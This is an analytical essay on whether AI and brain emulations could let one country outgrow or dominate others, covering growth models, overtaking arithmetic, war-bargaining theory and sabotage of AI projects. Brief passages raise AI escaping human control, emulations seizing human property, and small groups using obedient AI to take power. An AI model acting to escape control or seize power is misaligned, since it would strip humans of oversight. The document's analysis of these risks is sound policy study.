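Shulman argued that rulers keep the peace partly because killing foreigners loses them trading partners and killing their own subjects loses them taxpayers. This economic restraint disappears once people's work is worth less than the cost of feeding them, though moral restraints remain. He expected most governments with a large technological lead to plan on disarming their rivals, and to kill only to stop those rivals from acquiring the same technology.

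Hanson compared this reasoning to a "crazy paranoid rant". He argued that war is rare and has become rarer, and that emulations, unlike nuclear weapons, are useful for work. He expected countries to adopt them for the same reason they adopt any cheaper way of producing things. He also feared that talk of an all-or-nothing race would help cause one, because a country that believes its rivals will fight to the end has to prepare to do the same.

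Miller thought such a race would begin on its own. The first emulation might run slowly on very expensive hardware, but everyone would then expect emulations to become cheap eventually, and many people would expect them to dominate the economy within their lifetimes. He predicted that governments would spend trillions, and that the American and Chinese armed forces would each take large risks to win even if both would rather slow down. If so, a gradual arrival, which gives regulators the most warning, would also give the armed forces time to start racing.

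Yudkowsky said Hanson's fear of a self-fulfilling race would apply only in an intermediate case, where a leader would dominate if everyone kept discoveries secret but not if they shared them. If progress is smooth, nobody can get far enough ahead to dominate, whatever people believe. If one more discovery is enough for a takeover, sharing earlier ones will not prevent it. Neither side showed which of these cases describes emulation.

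Hanson is right that treating rivals as enemies can make them enemies. But Shulman wanted governments to develop emulations openly rather than race, under treaties backed by inspections, so that they would not have to trust the leader's motives. In 1994 Hanson himself named strong international agreements as one of the few things that could make a ban hold.

### Caplan on regulation and property

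Even the country most welcoming to emulations would probably slow their spread. Bryan Caplan, an economist who criticised *The Age of Em* on Econlib, thought something as simple as zoning could prevent the explosive growth that Hanson predicts. Hanson can reply that the emulation economy will start wherever the rules suit it best. Caplan answers that even the most permissive places have many rules, particularly for technologies that threaten those in power. This is a good objection to Hanson's timetable, because a city that doubled in size every month would need building permits and power lines faster than any government has ever approved them. The objection is weaker if a government wants the growth and can override its own planners.

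Caplan also doubted that humans would keep their property. Hanson compares humans to retirees, whom we don't rob even though they produce little, partly because robbing them would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on. Caplan replied that emulations would live through thousands of years in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40 percent per human year.

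His figure implies about 100 generations a year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39 percent. The result depends heavily on the 0.5 percent chance per generation, which he did not derive from evidence. At 0.05 percent, the yearly risk falls to about 5 percent. The risk might also fall over time if laws that had survived many generations became harder to overturn. Still, Caplan has identified a real difficulty for any government that plans to admit emulations in stages. If it reviews their rights and taxes every two years, the emulations will experience thousands of years between reviews.

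Caplan nevertheless doubts that emulations would revolt, because employers would choose to copy the most docile and hard-working people. He also asks why owners wouldn't use the threat of pain to make emulations work, since Stalin's nuclear scientists worked under threat of execution. An emulation without rights couldn't quit if its owner mistreated it, as a free worker can. Hanson replies in the comments below the article that control is not always easy, and points to how little of it shareholders have over the companies they own.

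A legislature would have to decide whether emulations may refuse work and leave. A right to leave would protect them from cruelty and make it harder for a government to use them as a loyal army. It would also help them organise against their human owners.

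## How large could the gap become if the technology speeds up growth?

If one country's output doubled every year while everyone else kept growing at today's pace, a country with 1 percent of world output would produce as much as all the others combined in about seven years. A similar country that adopted the technology three years later would end up with about one-seventh of the first country's output. These figures assume that machines can replace nearly all labour, that the first country can get the chips, energy and imports it needs, and that the others neither copy it nor cut it off. The assumption about imports is especially doubtful for a small country.

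### How soon could a permissive country overtake the rest?

Suppose a permissive country starts with a share s of world output and grows at rate g, while the rest of the world grows at a slower rate g′. Both are continuous rates, so an economy that doubles every D years grows at 0.693/D. After t years the country produces s × e^(gt) and the others produce (1 − s) × e^(g′t). The two are equal when

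t = ln((1 − s)/s) / (g − g′)

The table assumes that the rest of the world doubles its output every 15 years, the present pace according to Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. If doubling took 25 years, the 7.1 years in the table would fall to 6.9.

| Starting share of world output | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23 years | 10.7 years | 10 months |
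| 1% | 15.3 years | 7.1 years | 6.7 months |
| 25% | 3.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.6 months |

A country's starting size matters much less than its growth rate. If output doubles every year, a country a tenth the size of another needs only about three and a half more years to reach the same level. At about 10 percent a year, the rate China sustained while catching up with richer countries, a country with 1 percent of world output would need more than 90 years.

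No country has ever doubled its output every year, so the middle column depends on theory. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asked how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder used the American government's 2017 tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would be useless without workers to staff them. An economy that could manufacture its workers could put nearly everything into more machines, and Binder calculated that its physical output would double about once a year, even without new inventions. If people kept half the output for themselves, doubling would take 20 months, and the country with 1 percent would need about 12 years to match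 the rest.

Growth would also start slowly because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and raw metal to switch at once, as *The AI industrial explosion part 2* explains. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years. Overtaking would therefore take a few years longer than in the table.

Other economists expect a much smaller effect. In a paper they call very preliminary, Jones and Tonetti find that automation would raise output by only 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060, compared with a world where growth did not accelerate. In their model, the tasks that people still do limit total output. If they are right, a country could wait three years and lose little.

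Binder replies that if one task in 20 still needed a human, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran out. This argument works for tasks most people can learn, but less well for tasks that need rare skills.

Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines, but that automating research might not be enough by itself. A country that allowed AI in offices and laboratories but kept robots out of factories might therefore see little of this growth.

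Informed people disagree about how likely explosive growth is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define it as world output rising at least 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year. They think the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century is about even. In *The Great Inflection?*, an Asterisk debate about what would happen once AI did most human tasks, one participant put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and the other at 10 to 20 percent.

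### What would waiting cost?

Suppose two countries have economies of the same size, and one adopts the technology three years before the other. If the first country's economy doubles every year, it grows eightfold in that time while the second grows by about 15 percent, so the first ends up about seven times as large. If the second then adopts the technology and grows equally fast, the ratio stays the same. By Comin and Hobijn's figures for past technologies, getting every technology three years late lowers income by only about 6 percent.

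The gap depends on how many times output doubles during the delay. If output doubled every year, a six-month trial would reduce the size of a country's economy relative to the early adopter's by a factor of about 1.4. Britain took about six years to get from its first expert review of mitochondrial replacement to its first licence, and a delay that long would reduce it by a factor of almost 50. If output doubled every month, a six-month delay would create a slightly larger gap than that.

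For the first three years, a cautious government would see its neighbour building factories without becoming much richer, and could easily conclude that it was losing little by waiting. The sevenfold gap would open only once the neighbour was growing at full speed.

Rules that make the technology more expensive would do much less harm than rules that delay it. Robots and computer chips make up such a small part of Binder's automated economy that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely affect its growth. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, which summarises an interview with Binder, describes yearly doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. A government could therefore require costly safety equipment on every robot and lose little. It would do best to run any trials before the technology was ready for wide use.

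A cautious country might also let AI direct human workers before allowing robots to replace them. *The industrial explosion* estimates that better-instructed workers, better-run organisations and more people in manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold, though its estimates of each effect are uncertain. Output that doubled every year would grow that much in a little over three years.

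A late adopter can catch up if it grows faster than the leader, perhaps by buying finished robots and copying proven designs. If its economy doubled every nine months while the leader's still doubled every year, it would close a sevenfold gap in about eight years.

### What if growth keeps accelerating?

So far each country has doubled at a steady pace. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, considers what would happen if the pace kept rising. He asks whether the leading country could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world, just by growing, without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

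In his first argument, more output pays for more AI workers and robots, which in turn produce more output. As the economy grows, each doubling takes less time than the one before. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets the speed. A country twice as large doubles in half the time. Suppose country A starts at twice the size of country B, and B's first doubling would take ten years. A is three times B's size after five years, six times after eight and 11 times after nine. The equation gives A infinite output in year ten, so it must stop being true before then.

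When growth speeds up, a fixed lead in years becomes a growing lead in output. If two countries grow at 3 percent a year and one is 50 percent larger, the smaller is about 14 years behind. If both later follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years behind. Once the leader's output has doubled every two years for 14 years, the gap is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times larger.

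Davidson then accounts for trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so if the other countries all had the technology and traded with one another, a leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them, and a quarter would not be enough. He thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in American output relative to the rest of the world's would give the United States about 72 percent. The United States and its closest allies together already produce slightly more than half.

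Other countries can still outgrow a permissive country if they adopt the technology and trade with one another before that country produces half of world output. If they wait longer, they may be unable to catch up. By this reasoning, if a permissive country's output doubled every year, the rest of the world would have about seven years to respond to one that started with 1 percent of world output, but less than two years to respond to the United States.

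### Why the leader would have to try hard

No country can make everything it needs. To make advanced chips without trade, the United States would have to rediscover the Dutch firm ASML's methods for building the machines that print them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leading country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year it would recover quickly. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

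He worries more about copying, because the leader has to invent each new technology while the others can buy a product and take it apart. He points out that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 drew on American training methods.

Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would build the next generation of robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban profitable sales, even to friendly democracies, which would make the United States poorer for a time.

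Davidson concludes that a country or bloc with more than half of world output probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power might also do it, using obedient AI to run the government and block trade.

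A bloc might hesitate to outgrow everyone else because of the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop the bloc. Shared beliefs could hold it together, and if the leader were a single country, its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

### Could the others copy fast enough?

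Some readers of Davidson's post thought he had overestimated how much other countries could copy the leader. One argued that leaks and imitation happen at human speed. If the leader's AI made progress a hundred times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to understand a new product, and it would be obsolete by then. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would replace the people who now know the secrets and could leak them.

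Davidson replied that other countries would have AI as well. If AI can design a machine a hundred times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since the copier starts with more clues. It turned out that the reader was assuming only the leader would have very capable AI for the crucial months, while Davidson was assuming other countries could build or buy something close to it. He accepted that a six-month lead could be decisive if AI was improving fast enough.

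The gap between Chinese and American developers has been narrow so far, which favours Davidson's view, but it may not stay narrow once AI does most of the research.

The same reader doubted that Germany would gain much from having the robots on its soil. European colonisers built many mines, railways and plantations in Africa and Asia, often through peaceful trade, and most of the profit went abroad. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but answered that Germany could tax whatever its factories produced, which most colonies could not do.

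They also disagreed about companies such as ASML. Davidson thought ASML could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company, wait six months and sell to the runner-up instead. His critic thought a much more capable AI would get around a refusal, for instance by buying ASML or hiring its suppliers. Davidson replied that ASML had built up its equipment from many years of its suppliers' output, so replacing that equipment would still take months.

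### Space, and a single company

Davidson's second argument is about resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a far larger economy than any other. He isn't sure the leading country could take a larger share of these resources than it already has of world output. If a country with 60 percent of world output got 60 percent of the solar system's resources, its relative position would be unchanged.

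Space could still make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. But if the leader claimed 90 percent of the solar system while it was 90 percent of the world economy, the others would not have enough resources to catch up.

He also asks whether one company could outgrow the world. The world's productive capital, such as machines and buildings, is worth about $400 trillion. If a company started with $1 trillion of it and doubled its holdings every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. In the original post he guessed that machines would not copy themselves that quickly at first, but he later decided it was more plausible. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to stop it.

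### Could regulation hold the growth back?

Carl Shulman, who expected governments to seize the first brain emulations, doubts that ordinary regulation could stop AI-driven growth. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he argues that one permissive place is enough for it to happen. If the United States refused the construction it requires, and the United Arab Emirates could become a hundred times richer by allowing it, he expects the Emirates would go ahead. The Emirates produce about half a percent of world output, so if their output doubled every year, they would match everyone else in a little over eight years, not counting the slow start.

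Sceptics often point to technologies that regulation held back, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Shulman thinks these are poor comparisons. France gets cheap electricity from its reactors, but it can't supply the whole world, and the savings are small relative to a whole economy. Having too few nuclear power stations didn't cause any country to lose the Cold War. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had no substitute, so every great power either built them or relied on an ally that had. He thinks AI and robots would offer some of the same military advantage and far more wealth.

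Human challenge trials are a harder case for him, because every country passed them up in 2020 despite their large potential benefit. But most of the benefit from one country's trials would have gone to other countries, whereas a country that automated its factories could keep much of the gain.

Shulman thinks the great powers might agree to slow down. Growth at full speed would leave little time to deal with dangerous new weapons or with AI that escaped human control, and as much would change between elections four years apart as changed during the whole industrial revolution. Even people who favour progress might prefer an economy that doubles every year to one that doubles every month. Each government would fear that its rivals were going faster, so he thinks the most important step would be for the great powers to limit one another's military gains. He is reasonably hopeful that countries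 would avoid the maximum speed, but he doubts they would give up most of the growth.

If a country that started at 1 percent doubled its economy every year instead of every month, the rest of the world would have seven years to respond instead of seven months, according to the overtaking formula. A treaty could therefore be valuable to cautious countries even if it only slowed growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely that regulation will block explosive growth, though they don't rule it out. They say governments might try to block it by restricting very large training runs, forbidding AI to work unsupervised in places such as courts and hospitals, or using copyright law to keep data from developers. Limits on training are easier to enforce while training takes a vast number of chips, but developers keep finding ways to use fewer. They cite estimates that the computing power needed for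 a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a developer would need 23 to 256 times less computing power after six years, and officials would have to watch far more computers.

They expect control of AI to be real but imperfect, like control of nuclear weapons. But if just nine countries, the number that now have nuclear weapons, adopted a technology that doubled their output every year, the other countries' economies would soon be very small by comparison.

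Their historical example is England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, plans and people anyway, and the government gave up. This supports Davidson's point about copying, since it shows how hard it is for a leader to keep its technology to itself. But we can learn little from it about whether a government can keep a technology out of its own factories. Britain also pulled far ahead for a time despite the leaks.

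### Energy, land and chips

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and that people have built on less than 2 percent of its habitable land. They conclude that the world economy could grow about a hundredfold before sunlight or land ran short. Even a thousandfold rise takes only ten doublings, so an economy that doubled every year could hardly keep up that pace on Earth for much more than a decade.

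The overtaking formula leaves out limits on energy and land, which a small country would reach sooner. The United Arab Emirates cover about 84,000 square kilometres. Covering all of it with solar panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would supply about 4 trillion watts, roughly a fifth of what the world now uses. Electricity does more useful work than the same energy in fuel, but to match the rest of the world the country would probably still have to build nuclear plants, import fuel, or put panels at sea or on other countries' land.

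Raw materials are less of an obstacle. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so Binder thinks even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown a few times over, and an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* objected that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. Manufacturers would use less of both metals as prices rose, but gold is hard to replace in some electronics.

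The waste heat from so much energy use would also warm the whole planet, giving other countries a reason to object even if the permissive country's machines were perfectly safe.

Dependence on imports could stop a small country's growth much earlier. Binder's estimate describes a large economy that makes nearly all its own machinery, and no small country does. Suppose the permissive country needs imported parts worth a tenth of its output. When it produces 1 percent of world output, those parts amount to a thousandth of what the world makes. By the time its output equals that of the rest of the world, it needs a tenth of everything other countries produce, so it can't grow for long without their help unless it learns to make the parts itself. The sellers could automate their own factories to meet the demand, or raise their prices and take much of the gain.

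This gives the sellers power while the country is still small. An embargo on ordinary goods usually fails because one willing seller can break it, just as one permissive country can defeat a ban. Advanced chips are different because they have so few suppliers, and the American licensing rule of November 2026 already restricts foreign access to them. The one reader who thought even a small country could outgrow the world said it would need a long head start, and that nobody could attack it or impose a very strong embargo.

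The small permissive country in the overtaking calculation is the easiest to stop. The United States or China would be the hardest, because a large country with its own chip industry might keep growing through an embargo and would need less growth to overtake the others.

### Buying the output, or a share of it

A country that refused the technology could still import goods made with it. If robots abroad made cars, medicines and solar panels ever more cheaply, people in a cautious country could live better each year without allowing robots themselves. The overtaking formula compares quantities of goods and leaves out this fall in prices, so it overstates the difference in how well people would live.

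To buy those goods, the cautious country would need something to sell. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, expects countries that shut out the best AI to keep getting richer while their exports buy an ever smaller share of what the leaders make. He also thinks protection would spread. A manufacturer without good AI would struggle against foreign rivals that had it, so the government would have to protect that manufacturer too, and then others. He sees better prospects for countries that sell what the leading AI economies need than for those that build a second-best AI industry.

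Sellers might also refuse to sell. All the first users of Anthropic's Mythos model were in the United States, and the American government later used export controls to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 for a time. Leicht thinks lags of about two months could become normal. A lag that long would leave a country about 11 percent behind if economies doubled every year, but only a quarter of the leader's size if they doubled every month.

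People in cautious countries could also share in the growth by investing in the permissive country. After seven doublings, that country's output is 128 times its original level. If machines do nearly all the work, most of the income goes to whoever owns them. Foreigners who owned a tenth of the machines would be entitled to almost 13 times the country's original output, though owners would have to reinvest much of this to sustain the growth. A cautious government could buy shares for its citizens through a public fund. It would have to buy early, before prices rose, and keep investing so that new shares did not dilute its holding.

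Foreign shareholders would depend on the permissive country's government to honour their claims. It could tax them heavily or seize their holdings, and by then they might have no way to retaliate. Even if it kept its word, the factories would still be on its territory. A cautious country could become very rich from its shares and still depend on a foreign government that could use those factories to make weapons.

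## Would a widening gap lead to war?

A country that expects to be much weaker in a few years has a reason to attack while it can still win, even if a deal would leave both sides better off. Nuclear weapons make such an invasion unlikely among the great powers. They do less to prevent sabotage, which is cheaper and easier to deny. Rivals have the strongest motive to attack when one country is about to pull far ahead. When several countries are about equally advanced, the greater danger is an accident, because each has a reason to skip safety work.

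### Why a promise is not enough

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on their chances of winning could both do better by dividing the prize to match those chances. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because a side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to keep it. No court can hold a great power to a bargain the way a court within a country can enforce a contract.

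Suppose a cautious country is losing ground to a permissive one. In each of two periods they divide a prize worth 1, such as trade or influence. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both. Any war lowers the cautious country's payoff by 0.1. It would win a first-period war with probability 0.7, so attacking then has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

If the cautious country keeps the peace, the most it can get in the first period is the whole prize. In the second period, the permissive country sets the terms and offers the cautious country just enough that it would gain nothing by fighting.

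- If the cautious country's chance of winning has fallen to 0.2 by then, fighting would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so that is all it gets. Peace gives it at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and it attacks now.
- If its chance has fallen only to 0.5, it gets 0.4 in the second period. Peace can then give it as much as 1.4, which is better than war.

The cautious country attacks only if the chance is below 0.4. In that case, both countries would do better with a deal than with a war. The cautious country could take 1 now and 0.35 later, for a total of 1.35, which is more than the 1.3 it expects from war. The permissive country would keep 0.65, which is more than the 0.6 or less it could expect from fighting. But both governments know in advance that the permissive country will need to hand over only 0.1 in the second period.

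This example assumes that both sides know the odds, that a war settles everything for good, and that the cautious country can stop its decline only by fighting. The result also depends on who sets the later terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most that a rising country could credibly offer. A rising country with a 0.8 chance of winning would fight rather than accept less than 0.8 minus its cost of war. So a cautious country that bargained well could get 0.2 plus that cost in the second period, and would attack only if the cost was below 0.1.

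Powell also gives a condition for a dispute that continues indefinitely between governments that care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining country attacks if

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is a sudden, lasting fall in its chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys for good. If war destroys a tenth, a fall of about 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot fall by more than 100 points.

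Fearon stresses that the declining country fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an invasion. Japan had to accept such a peace when it signed the unequal treaties of the 1850s. One of Fearon's examples is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but Iraq could have charged more for oil if it had gained control of much more of the Gulf's supply. A country that made most of the world's robots would have the same kind of power over its customers.

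### What weakens the motive

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that this logic would lead to a great war, because they can push d well above one half for both sides. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that AGI would not change this. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon at once with a plan it could never test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its control systems off any network. Fearon also doubts that AGI would produce a perfect missile defence, so even a far richer country could not safely invade a nuclear one. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons.

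Nuclear weapons also limit how bad the later peace can become, since a country that has fallen far behind can still retaliate against an invader. But most countries have no nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller points out in another chapter that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its missiles might still strike first.

Slower growth makes war less likely if the gap widens over a longer period than governments plan for. A leader who plans for the next ten years has little reason to fight over a decline that takes fifty years. An American economy that doubled every year would leave other countries very little time to bargain.

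The rising country can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that when a European power gained territory, it was once expected to let its rivals gain some too. In the example, the permissive country might put some of its data centres and robot factories on the cautious country's soil, so that the cautious country's chance of winning falls only to 0.5 instead of 0.2. The cautious country would then accept 0.9 now and 0.4 later, leaving the permissive country 0.7 in all, more than it could get from a war. Giving the cautious country shares in the permissive country's companies would be a weaker guarantee, because the permissive country could seize them later.

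### Does inspection help?

Fearon and Powell assume that the shift in power happens without anyone choosing it, as it might through economic growth. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts come from a government's decision to invest in its military. If rivals can see the investment, they can threaten to attack, so the government has no reason to start it. If they can't, the government may try to complete it in secret. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

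The invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern, since the American government acted against weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have. The political scientist David Lake, replying to Debs and Monteiro on the blog Duck of Minerva, explains that their model relies on a lag between paying for weapons and having them, and that the rival can attack only during this lag.

Inspection therefore helps more against a secret project that a threat could deter than against open growth, because the two countries in the example fight despite knowing everything about each other. Transformative AI could pose both dangers. Inspectors might reassure a country that nobody was secretly training a military model, but they might also confirm that its neighbour's economy was about to outgrow its own.

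### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have attacked rivals' technology before, most often to stop them building nuclear weapons. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases since 1941, and their study of the consequences covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Most took place during wars already under way. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) counts only two in peacetime: Israel's bombing of the Osiraq reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. That count evidently leaves out American missile strikes on Iraq in the 1990s, after the Gulf War.

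Governments considered many other attacks and decided against them. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann describes how President Kennedy's officials discussed sending saboteurs from Taiwan to wreck Chinese nuclear plants, or even hitting the plants with small nuclear weapons. India approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant and got no encouragement.

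States that attacked nuclear programs had usually fought the target before, and the targets were authoritarian states. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), a statistical study, found no sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deterred attacks. But in Fuhrmann's own cases, American officials gave up on bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and Indian officials feared condemnation. Such fears may decide individual cases without showing up as a general pattern.

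The peacetime attacks appear to have delayed the target's programme modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when the attacker's legal case was also weakest. France refused to continue helping Iraq after the 1981 Osiraq raid. But an attack can also drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security, according to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. Iraq turned to secret enrichment after the raid, and American bombers missed part of that programme in 1991 because they did not know it existed.

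In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that bombing Iran would work, because Iran had spread its facilities out, might have hidden others and had the experts to rebuild. They also thought an attack less likely because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries first exchanged direct missile and air strikes in 2024.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025 and also killed nuclear scientists. Targeting scientists is an old tactic, and researchers writing for Georgia Tech count at least four countries that have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a site at Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days and killed about a thousand people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

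President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment plants. A leaked early assessment from American military intelligence put the delay to its nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was one to two years. Iran then restricted inspections. At the end of 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched most of the way to weapons grade. The strikes seriously damaged the plants but left outsiders knowing less about the programme.

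### Would governments sabotage AI projects?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect governments to treat AI projects in much the same way. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, endangers its rivals. If it loses control of the AI, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others.

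Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore predict that rivals would sabotage any such attempt, starting with cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalating as far as missile strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares attack because the other would destroy it in return. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

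Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two advantages that superintelligence might bring. A cyberweapon that shut down rivals' infrastructure would let a country coerce them while leaving their nuclear weapons intact. A way to find every submarine and mobile launcher, or to shoot down every missile, would remove nuclear deterrence. Fearon doubts that anyone could rely on such a breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a government might not want to wait to find out, and they point out that even the pacifist Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

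Sabotage could delay an AI project, as it could a nuclear programme, because the largest data centres are conspicuous and thousands of advanced chips take time to replace. But a developer can copy a finished model to other sites, so bombing the data centre that trained it may achieve nothing. An effective attack would have to come early, before anyone could show that the project was dangerous. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium enrichment, but governments have no comparable way to tell whether a training run is a bid for dominance. In Debs and Monteiro's model, this kind of doubt leads to attacks on innocent countries.

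*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seems close. But it warns that deterrent threats could escalate into military conflict, and doubts that they could do more than slow AI down. If developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Better security, which safety advocates usually want, would then make war more likely.

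Mueller raises the problem of attribution. Unlike a missile strike, a corrupted training run may look like an ordinary bug. A country can hardly deter sabotage by threatening revenge if it cannot tell who attacked it, or whether anyone did. It might also blame a rival for its own engineers' mistake. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that governments reduce such dangers by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see into them.

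Other critics would rather not rely on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever a rival's AI can do, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This would weaken the commitment problem, because a country that can withstand a rival's advantage loses less by letting the rival gain it, but it works only if defences can keep up.

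The nuclear record gives little reason to expect open strikes between the United States and China. Fuhrmann lists only one attack on a nuclear-armed country's facilities, in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor and came nowhere near it. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969 but did not. Covert sabotage is easier to imagine. Stuxnet, an American and Israeli computer worm, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war.

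### One country far ahead, or several side by side?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one country develops it. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability low in absolute terms. They also find that a country would be more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from gaining one.

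That second finding reverses the roles in the example. The cautious country has a motive to attack while the gap is opening, but it may not be sure that the gap is real. Once the permissive country is far ahead, it knows what the technology can do and has better weapons. If others then begin to catch up, it has a motive to attack because its advantage is shrinking. Shulman feared this situation, and Hanson thought that people might bring it about by talking about it.

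Refusing to sell chips to a small permissive country is far less violent than bombing it, but it can also give that country a reason to attack while it still can. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off the oil on which Japan's navy depended, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, while it still had fuel. Powell shows that disputes over a source of power are especially dangerous if control of it shifts the balance of power all at once. His examples include the Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel. Taiwan's chip factories could be another such source of power, although a war would probably wreck them.

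Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model the race between near-equals in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets a payoff of 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another.

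Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader's skill is higher by L. If the leader takes care s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own care to just below s − L. Doing so is worth about s − L, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The leader therefore keeps its place as long as

s ≤ L / e

With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can set its level of care at 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader can set its level of care at only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the teams are exactly tied, they take no care.

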